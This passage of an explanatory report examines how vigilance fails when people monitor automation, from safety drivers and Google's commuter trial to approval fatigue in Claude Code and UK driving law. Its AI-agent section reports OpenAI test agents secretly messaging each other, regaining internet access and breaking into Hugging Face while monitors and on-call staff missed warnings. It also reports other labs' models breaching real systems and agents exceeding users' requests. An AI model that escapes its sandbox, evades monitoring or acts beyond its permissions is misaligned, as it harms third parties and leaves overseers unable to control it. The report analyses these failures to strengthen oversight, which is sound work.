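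The benefit of a break does not last, because attention starts to decline again once the person resumes watching. In the studies of people at work, detection began to fall within 5 to 15 minutes. So Uber's new rule of a break after two hours helps with tiredness but leaves plenty of time for attention to decline. Sharpe and Tyndall cite air traffic control as a better example, with breaks at intervals based on vigilance research.

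Even frequent breaks have a limited effect. On the best of the three detection curves described earlier, people missed 15 percent of signals at the start of a watch and 25 percent at the end. If the miss rate rises steadily over the first half-hour and then levels off, people miss an average of about 24 percent over two hours without a break. If each break restored them completely, they would miss 20 percent with a break every half-hour and about 17 percent with a changeover every ten minutes. No schedule of breaks would bring the figure below 15 percent, because even fresh people miss that many.

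Changing over also takes time, because the new monitor has to find out what is going on. Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves at least 15 minutes for this. Two people in a test car usually have to stop before they can swap seats. Rotation suits a control room, where the next monitor can first sit beside the current one for a few minutes.

### Planted test events

To counter the prevalence effect, airports use software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted the weapons. The added images make weapons seem more common, so screeners become readier to report one. The feedback also shows them the targets they missed, which should interrupt the vicious circle that Gawron describes.

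Suppose one bag in 1,000 contains a real knife. If the airport added fake knives until one bag in ten seemed to contain one, the ideal observer in the earlier table would miss 22 percent of knives instead of 79 percent, but the airport would also do more needless searches.

Planted events also measure the miss rate, which is very hard to measure otherwise. Someone who sees ten fakes a shift sees 300 in 30 shifts, enough to test a claim that they miss fewer than 1 percent. Fakes that keep arriving during ordinary work measure how people perform on the job, unlike failures staged on a closed track. The result is valid only if the fakes resemble real targets. If people learn to recognise a fake by its blurred edges, they will score well and still miss a real knife.

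Planted events are difficult to use on the road. A company cannot put an imaginary pedestrian in front of a windscreen, and a driver who braked hard for one might cause a real collision. Making the car commit driving errors on purpose would create the danger the driver is there to prevent. A company could flash a symbol on the dashboard for the driver to respond to, but this mostly measures how well people notice symbols. Planted events would work better for staff who watch vehicles remotely on a screen, because software can alter the picture and intercept the response.

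### Handing back the controls

Another way to break up a watch is to have people do part of the work themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996, and Cabrall and colleagues report that people who temporarily took over a task from the automation monitored it better afterwards than people whose automation ran without interruption. Doing the task by hand may remind people how it can go wrong, and it disrupts their settled view of the machine, which Parasuraman and colleagues had blamed for complacency in 1993.

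Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched people between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with shorter cycles but had to work harder. The researchers concluded that very short cycles disrupt performance when people have several tasks.

The timing of a handover also affects how well people take control. In 2014, Merat and colleagues used a moving driving simulator to compare returning control on a fixed schedule with returning it when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. People controlled the car better with the fixed schedule, which let them predict the handover. Returning control in response to inattention gives drivers the wheel when they are least ready for it.

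*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army by Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), recommends adaptive automation, which estimates the pilot's workload from measurements such as heart activity and eye movements. It takes over tasks when the pilot has too much to do and gives some back when the pilot has too little. The review warns that a badly managed handover can be catastrophic, so it calls for clear signals of when and why control is changing. A safety driver would need the same signals, and the car would have to keep driving until the driver was ready to take over.

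A fixed schedule of manual driving is simpler for a test programme. A safety driver who drives by hand for ten minutes of every hour has to put their phone away for those ten minutes, but can pick it up again afterwards. The company also loses a sixth of its automated test time.

Some driver-assistance systems share control with the driver continuously, letting the driver adjust the steering within the lane without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of cars with these systems were 40 to 48 percent less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. A road trial would be stronger evidence, because the owners were describing what they would do, and people who buy these cars may already be more cautious.

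Cabrall and colleagues also discuss the design researcher Donald Norman's suggestion that a car could seem less capable than it is, so that drivers take more care. The 1993 experiment gives this some support, since people watched an inconsistent computer more closely than a consistent one. But the carmaker would have to deceive its customers, and drivers who discovered the deception might then trust the car too much.

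### Which remedies should come first?

Cabrall and colleagues reviewed research on how to keep people engaged while they supervise automation. They sorted the recommendations of 34 publications into six approaches. Three raters gave one point to the main approach in each publication and half a point to the secondary one.

| Approach | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Support the person's understanding | Clearer displays of what the system is doing | 34 |
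| Reduce the amount of supervision | Periods of manual control | 33.5 |
| Use information from the surroundings | Displays that relate the car to nearby traffic | 32 |
| Train, select or reward people | Practice with failures | 23.5 |
| Change how the task feels | Help that works in the background | 5.5 |
| Avoid the supervising role | No Level 2 systems | 3 |

These points show which approaches researchers recommend, not whether they work. The raters all chose the same main approach for only six of the 34 publications, and only two of the publications concerned cars. Avoiding the role also scored low partly because of the search. Cabrall and colleagues acknowledge that someone who thinks people should not supervise automation at all is unlikely to write about how to keep them engaged in it.

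Prendez ranks 18 remedies by convenience, meaning whether people can keep using them without outside help. Breaks, caffeine, sugary drinks, chewing gum and meditation rank highest, and electrical stimulation of the brain is among the lowest. Chewing gum's high rank is based on one experiment with 13 people. Prendez excluded studies that found no significant effect, so his review cannot show how often a remedy fails. Of the studies he included, 71 percent took place in laboratories.

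For a company that tests vehicles on public roads, a camera with a short time limit should probably come first. It responds within seconds, works on every shift and catches the kind of long glances away from the road that led to the Tempe crash. A second operator comes next, preferably with different information from the first, because a camera cannot detect a wandering mind. Short watches are worth adding but will prevent only a minority of misses. Planted events rank near the top wherever people work from a screen, since they also show whether the other remedies are working. Buttons and steering-wheel sensors come last, because people can satisfy them without looking at the road.

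The order also depends on how much new watching each remedy creates. A supervisor who has to watch live video of 20 safety drivers and spot the one who looks down has another vigilance task, with rare events and a dull screen. If the camera alerts the supervisor, the supervisor only has to respond, but someone still has to check that the cameras work and that supervisors act on the alerts. A company avoids most of this extra work if the car slows down by itself whenever its driver looks away for too long.

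## Do people who supervise AI agents face the same problem?

A person who supervises an AI agent also watches a machine that is usually right, but one that works on files, accounts and servers instead of on a road. The agent may stop before each action and show an approval prompt. The person may watch the agent's actions on a screen and interrupt if one looks wrong. Or the person may check the work after the agent has finished, often with the help of a summary the agent has written. These three supervisors correspond to the approver, the continuous watcher and the reviewer in the warehouse.

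Most of the evidence comes from programming, and much of it concerns Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code. Until August 2026, it asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

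### Approval fatigue

People who click "approve" often enough may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In March 2026, the company reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent in August.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of commands. The rise from 93 to 97 percent is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have improved in the meantime.

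When the agent shows users a plan for the whole task, they reject it 39 percent of the time. This shows that they read the plans, but people often reject a plan because they want something different, so it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one.

Users' settings are better evidence that many find the prompts a nuisance. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered programs that can run any code, so they came close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

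People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Blockchain News reports that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Growing trust may not be the whole reason. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's study, notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been changing the setting to suit their preferences.

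The same experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as interrupting when something seems unusual, which would mean they still supervise the agent, but differently. However, a turn can contain many actions, so users who interrupt a larger share of turns may still interrupt less often per action. If a new user's turns contain five actions each and an experienced user's contain 20, the new user interrupts once every 100 actions and the experienced user about once every 222.

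Switching to automatic approval also gives these users a harder job, because they now have to watch the agent continuously instead of approving each action. One change to the settings can therefore create a vigilance dependency. Anthropic found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, which gives them plenty of time to get used to an agent that seldom fails.

### One dangerous command among many

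To find out how well people review prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, a separate AI model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company's figures are detailed enough to calculate how often the testers and the classifier agreed.

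| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using the testers as well as the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. As with two operators in a test car, the second check adds less than you would expect from its catch rate alone.

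The testers also got worse during a session. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early, and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but the testers may also have come to expect harmless prompts after seeing so many, as Craig's account of the decrement would predict. Some of the drop could come from differences between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

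These testers failed more than eight times in ten, while HSE's figure for a plant operator who hears an alarm is one in ten. A prompt is a much weaker signal than an alarm because it looks the same whether or not anything is wrong.

The study has several weaknesses. Anthropic used it to justify a change to its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result describes the group and doesn't show how reliable any one person is. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so readers can't tell whether testers failed to recognise danger or were ready to approve everything.

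The classifier may also do worse in practice. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17 percent. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. An AI model graded the harm. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it does not measure the risk of an ordinary session.

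On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Most of the time, the user no longer has to approve each action, and a prompt is more likely to mean that something is wrong.

### *Looks Fine to Me*

People who check an agent's finished work have more time than someone facing a prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people use that time. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had been doing well. Some knew they were doing this, but others noticed only when something went visibly wrong. One, for example, discovered that an AI had cited an article that did not exist.

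The researchers then asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

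Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. After 79 percent of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than the compulsory check, but often the wrong thing. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

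In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In 40 cases, they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. In five of the 35, the participant had the evidence on the screen but did not recognise what it meant.

This failure differs from the one in Tempe. Participants were looking at the code and did not have to react within seconds, yet they still missed the error. That is closer to automation bias than to a lapse of attention, so devices that detect where people look would be of little help. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a heart-rate watch, and neither reliably predicted whether they would find the defect. Time spent was a better predictor. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not.

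A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but most of that effect seemed to disappear after a single task with correct code. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

In real work, people could miss a larger or smaller share of defects. A third of the study's tasks had a silent defect, far more than most users would expect from a good agent, so the prevalence effect would probably be stronger outside the study. But one participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high. The share of defects fixed also ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks. No group wrote the code by hand, so the study does not show whether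 using an agent left more errors in the code than working without one.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent gradually makes people worse at supervising it, applying Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who use AI. They also point out that an agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can follow.

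People who supervise AI agents also face a danger that Bainbridge's operators did not. Companies use people's responses to train and evaluate AI models. If tired overseers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training may favour agents that write summaries that way, and these summaries make the next overseer's judgement even worse.

The position paper reports no new experiment. Studies of agents support some of its claims, while others depend on research into older automation or chatbots.

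| Claim | Evidence from AI agents | Evidence carried over |
|---|---|---|
| People approve without reading | Users' own accounts and Anthropic's description of approval fatigue | Experiments on complacency and automation bias |
| People lose track of what the system is doing | A study of developers who felt distant from the code they had to review | Research on the out-of-the-loop problem |
| People lose the skills they need | Mostly users' own accounts | Bainbridge's argument and studies of other AI tools |
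| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to supervise | None; the authors call it a potential loop | Studies of chatbots that flatter their users |

The central claim, about lost skills, has the weakest direct support. None of the agent studies that Mitchell and colleagues describe tracks how many errors the same overseers catch over months. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the evidence as initial.

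In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often delegated work to agents found about as many defects as people who seldom did. This is only weak evidence against the claim that long use makes overseers much worse, because the study was small and the frequent users may have started out as better programmers. The decline among Anthropic's testers shows that people get worse at reviewing prompts within a single session, but it doesn't show that they lose skill over months.

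One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.

*Looks Fine to Me* found some evidence that people adapt. Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, but between rounds the researchers showed them which of their solutions had failed. Most users never get such a report, so they have less chance to learn.

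Another objection is that better tools, with clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that explanations only help if people pay attention to them, can be wrong, and can make people trust a system too much. Better tools also don't stop managers from setting targets that leave no time for review.

The last objection is that human oversight will become obsolete once developers can reliably train AI systems to do what people want. The reply is that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety policies rely on overseers today. The training also depends partly on ratings from people, who may themselves be tired or too trusting.

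That is a good answer to someone who wants to abolish oversight now, but it is less effective against the narrower proposal to let a separate program review routine commands because it catches more than a person does. Mitchell and colleagues would probably accept this in part, since their remedies include automatic checks that save people's attention for decisions requiring judgement.

Their other remedies include breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and planting known errors in an agent's output. A company could also track whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, but they warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, someone told to spend ten minutes on each review can leave the window open and do something else.

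They also want companies to assign oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from the output. A programmer who approves an agent's commands usually wants the task finished, and every refusal delays their own work, whereas a safety driver has no comparable reason to let the car keep going.

### How far the comparison with driving goes

Supervising a good AI agent is much like supervising a good automated car. Dangerous errors are rare, the system's record gives people little reason to check, and sessions can last for hours. But three differences affect which remedies will work.

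An agent that has asked for permission can usually wait for the answer, so a programmer who isn't sure about a command has time to look it up or ask a colleague. A safety driver has much less time, because a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres in a second. But the programmer has this extra time only while the agent keeps asking. Under automatic approval, a command can delete files in less than a second, which leaves a person watching less time to react than Rafaela Vasquez had.

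Software can also log every command an agent runs, so a company can find out afterwards what happened and how often its reviewers missed something. The log must not come only from the agent. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task-State Governance* that when an agent's own report is the only evidence, users cannot verify what changed. A log helps most when someone can still undo the damage, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup. It helps less when an agent has published a password, because the company can't make it secret again.

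The volume of work makes agents harder to supervise than cars. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Dubach, investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions from roughly four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Reviewing each action for 30 seconds would take 147 hours, or more than 18 eight-hour shifts.

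*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems with several agents. A driver has one road to watch, but several agents can take more actions than a person can follow. Software then has to select what the person sees, and the person depends on it to select the right things.

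### Who was watching OpenAI's tests?

AI companies test unreleased models much as Uber tested unfinished cars, and they also need a way to catch a dangerous action in time. The Hugging Face incident began during internal tests of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged messages without permission, reached the internet and broke into outside systems.

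Automated monitors at OpenAI read models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on the tests in question. Security tools watched the company's network, and staff were on call to answer their alerts.

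The staff had several warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some and failed to act on others. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant the messages were |
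| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring systems raised an alert after an internal service failed | Staff took the service offline and tightened access; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
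| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The agents sent their first unauthorised message on 12 May, ten weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening. They regained internet access on 8 July, 11 days before the alert that led to the discovery. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and the intrusion was over about a week before OpenAI connected it with its own tests.

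Alarms sounded and people answered them, so this was not a lapse of vigilance like the one in Tempe. On 27 June they identified the right test but judged that it could continue. They were more like the crew of the *Royal Majesty*, who had evidence that something was wrong but found a harmless explanation for it. More attentive staff might have made the same decision if they did not know what the internal team had seen in May.

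In its shorter account, OpenAI does not say whether it had assigned anyone to watch these tests as they ran, and it does not mention the alert of 27 June. It says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They wanted to understand how the models behaved, not how well people had supervised them. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200, which gives an idea of how much anyone watching live would have had to follow.

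OpenAI now requires monitoring of chains of thought whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use software tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company is also watching more closely which tools agents use and what they do with them. When a monitor detects dangerous behaviour, it now pages researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity for the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

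The 30-minute rule is probably the most useful of these changes. In June, the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to pause, so activity no longer continues by default when a responder doesn't understand an alert. But the rule still allows half an hour, and agents working at the average pace of the July intrusion would take about 80 more actions in that time. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

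OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this estimate after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on one in June.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, said their models had broken into real systems during tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its tests dated back to April. The breaches therefore went unnoticed for at most about four months, and possibly much less, because Anthropic may have discovered them well before announcing them.

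### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, intervene, and override, reverse or disregard what the system has done. They must also stay alert to automation bias and to their own tendency to rely on the system too much.

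They do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028. An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, so most of the programmers described here would fall outside Article 14 even then.

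The article gives overseers powers that many monitors lack, including the power to override a system, which matters a great deal when someone notices a problem. But it also calls for them to stay alert to a bias that training and instructions have not reliably removed in experiments. Anthropic's testers could have refused any command with one click, but 86 percent approved the dangerous one. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically follow them. A regulator could find out by requiring companies to plant known errors in a system's output and report how many their overseers catch.

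## How can a system stay safe when nobody notices in time?

A designer who cannot keep people attentive can build a system that stays safe without their attention. Google chose this approach for its cars more than a decade ago, after lending prototypes to its own employees.

### Google's commuter trial

In autumn 2012, Google asked employees from outside its self-driving team to use its Lexus test cars on their way to work. Waymo, the company that Google's project became, describes the trial in *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). Volunteers drove onto the freeway themselves, settled into one lane and then switched on the automation. Google told them to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do this and knew that a camera was filming them.

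Over the following weeks, volunteers paid less attention than they had promised. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop so he could charge his phone. Volunteers also found the commute less tiring, and one woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. Since watching automation is tiring, some may have felt fresher because they had stopped watching.

Waymo showed reporters videos of the tests in 2017. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) describes employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that a couple of days after the nap, the company gave up on designs that need a driver. He later added that Google had warned volunteers it would take the car away from anyone who did not stay alert (Crider, 2020).

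A promise, a camera and the threat of losing the car did not keep these people attentive. The camera seems only to have recorded them, so the trial did not test an alert that sounds after two seconds. Google's account also leaves out how many people took part and what share of them lapsed. Krafcik joined in 2015 and was retelling other people's experience. Waymo also benefits from the argument that rival designs are unsafe. But the lapses are on video, and IIHS later saw similar behaviour in drivers who borrowed a Tesla or a Volvo.

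Google also considered letting drivers relax until an alert called them back. It cited one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds. A car at 65 mph covers about 500 metres in 17 seconds. Even a driver who takes the wheel in time may not understand the traffic around the car. Google therefore decided to develop cars that never need the passenger to take over, partly because such cars could carry people who cannot drive.

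### Test drivers at Google and Waymo

This decision applied to the finished product. In January 2016, Google still had test drivers on board the 55 cars that were driving themselves on public streets (Google, 2016).

Fortune (2016) reports that these drivers took control for safety reasons 69 times over one reporting period. Google's simulations suggested that 13 of these takeovers had prevented the car from touching something. The software would have been at fault in ten cases, and another driver's recklessness caused the other three. Only five of the 13 happened in 2015, when the cars drove 370,000 miles in 11 months, or one every 74,000 miles. A full-time test driver averaging 25 mph would have needed about 18 months to encounter one.

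That is rare enough to make a person's attention unreliable, according to Koopman's account of the "valley of degraded supervision". Because all 13 cases are successes, they don't give a miss rate. So even a company that has decided never to rely on its passengers may rely on its test drivers for years, unless it builds other protection into the tests.

### Automatic protection and safe stops

A company can fit a prototype with a separate device that brakes when a collision is close, and leave it on during every test. Uber instead switched off Volvo's automatic braking. The separate device should have its own sensors, computer and power supply. It should do a simpler job than the main software, such as checking whether anything solid is in the way, without classifying the object or predicting its path.

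Suppose a prototype would hit something once every 10,000 miles if nobody intervened, and the separate brake prevents nine out of ten of these collisions. With the safety driver asleep, the car would have one collision every 100,000 miles. A driver who prevented nine out of ten would achieve the same rate, but people catch a smaller share of failures as they become rarer. The brake's catch rate doesn't fall just because failures are rare, although it can fall if the remaining ones are harder to prevent.

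If the main system detects that it cannot continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition without human help. To finish that manoeuvre after a fault, it needs enough working sensors, steering, brakes and power. A car braking gently from 65 mph, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about ten seconds and 140 metres to stop. If its backup computer can only brake, the car will stop in a live traffic lane, but it may reach the hard shoulder if the backup can also steer for those ten seconds.

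### Remote help that the car requests

Sometimes a car can stop safely but cannot determine how to continue, for example when a parked lorry blocks its lane. It can then send a request to a remote employee and wait. The employee doesn't have to watch video all day, but the car must stay safe until the employee answers.

A fleet of 300 cars, each requesting help once every five hours, would send the office one request a minute. If each request takes two minutes to answer, five employees can easily cope. But if a power cut turns off the traffic lights and all 300 cars request help at about the same time, the five employees have two hours of work, and the average car waits about an hour.

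A machine must recognise that something is wrong before it can stop safely or request help. Mistaking a closed lane for an open one would prompt neither response. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo robotaxis drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones.

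### Limits on speed and place

California's DMV responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems, and its cars still operate on surface streets. Such a limit removes a hazard without anyone having to detect it, and lower speeds give every other safety layer more time to work.

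A company can also start in a small area and expand later. The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* reports that Motional, a robotaxi developer, carried Uber passengers in Las Vegas with a person behind the wheel from March 2026 and removed that person in December. The driverless cars serve only the downtown district, set pick-up points on the Strip, and some shopping and entertainment areas. Motional plans to expand to the places with the most demand. Each new area can bring hazards the old one lacked, so a car that was safe without a monitor downtown may need one elsewhere.

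### Tests in which the software cannot hurt anyone

Some tests do not put the public at risk. Waymo begins its expansion with trials on closed courses, then tests in phases on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Google used to try each software fix over many simulated miles before testing it on the road.

Engineers can also run the software in a car that a person drives. The software receives the sensor data and records what it would have done, but does not control the steering or brakes. If Uber had done this in Tempe, its software could have misjudged Elaine Herzberg's path without affecting the car. The driver would also have had a reason to look at the road, because the car would not have steered itself.

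This method works best for errors that the recording alone can reveal, such as a pedestrian whom the software never recognised. It works less well for judging how the software drives. If the software would have braked and the person did not, the recording doesn't show where the car and surrounding traffic would have been a few seconds later. Engineers have to simulate the rest, including how other people would have reacted. Simulations and closed tracks also contain only the situations that somebody thought to include.

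### Limits for software agents

A company can often limit an AI agent more easily than it can limit a car, because it controls what the agent can reach. An agent that maintains a shop's website may need to read product descriptions, but it doesn't need to delete customer records. If the company gives it an account that cannot delete them, a mistaken command to do so will fail even if a tired employee approves it.

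If an agent does need to delete files, the software can keep them in a holding area for 30 days. Anyone who checks the log within that time can undo a deletion, so nobody has to watch continuously for one they might have less than a second to stop. Emails can similarly wait ten minutes before they leave the company, although they can't be recalled afterwards.

The agent should also wait if nobody answers an approval prompt. Waiting is the software equivalent of a vehicle's controlled stop, and it is usually safer because a paused program does not block a road. But an agent that pauses halfway through moving a shop's payment system may leave the shop unable to take payments, so engineers have to choose points where it can stop without causing damage.

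These limits can fail too, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A company should therefore enforce the limits with software that the agent cannot change, and test whether the agent can get round them.

### The UK's legal test

Under section 1 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no one is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel this way safely and legally in the places and conditions it is meant for.

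A car that is safe only while somebody watches it therefore fails the test, no matter how rarely that person has to act. The law firm Slaughter and May concludes that systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road should not qualify. The Act does not say that the individual has to be in the car, so its wording also appears to cover a remote employee who watches live video, ready to press a stop button.

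The Act does allow cars that request a person to take over. Ministers must set requirements to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the person can perceive the request and has enough time to respond. The car must keep driving safely and legally during that time, and must handle the situation safely if the person never responds. For journeys with nobody in charge, ministers can license an operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems.

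This part of the Act was not yet in force at the end of May 2026. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle under it until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft in June, in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft holds vehicles to the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver, which the government considers higher than that of an average driver. It has no explicit principle about driving without human monitoring because the government considered this implicit. In October, officials still had to analyse the responses, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. The target for full implementation is the second half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*.

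Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to run pilot services without a safety driver. But when Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, they used ordinary private hire licences. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that these licences require a driver who is ready to intervene and legally responsible throughout the journey. By then, nobody had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. The Act's rule on monitoring therefore does not remove the vigilance dependency from services that use a safety driver.

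A safety driver may also make it harder for an injured person to claim compensation. Under a 2018 law, the insurer must pay when a car that is driving itself causes an accident, and the victim does not have to prove negligence. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) argues that this rule probably does not apply if someone has to supervise the car. The victim might then have to show that the safety driver or a company was negligent, which puts the driver in something like the role Elish called a moral crumple zone.

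The government also wants to stop companies from misleading drivers about whether they have to watch the road. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) announced regulations that reserve words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for vehicles that the authorities have approved or listed as able to drive themselves safely. Tesla probably could not call its driver assistance Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under such a rule.

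### An audit in five steps

A company does not need a new law to look for vigilance dependencies. It can work through these steps before a test begins:

1. List the hazards, including those that a safe stop could create.
2. For each hazard, name the person or device that detects it.
3. Work out how much time there is between the first sign of the hazard and the last moment at which somebody or something can prevent harm.
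4. Ask for the measured detection rate under realistic conditions. "A trained operator" is not a rate.
5. Assume that the monitor is absent, and write down what happens.

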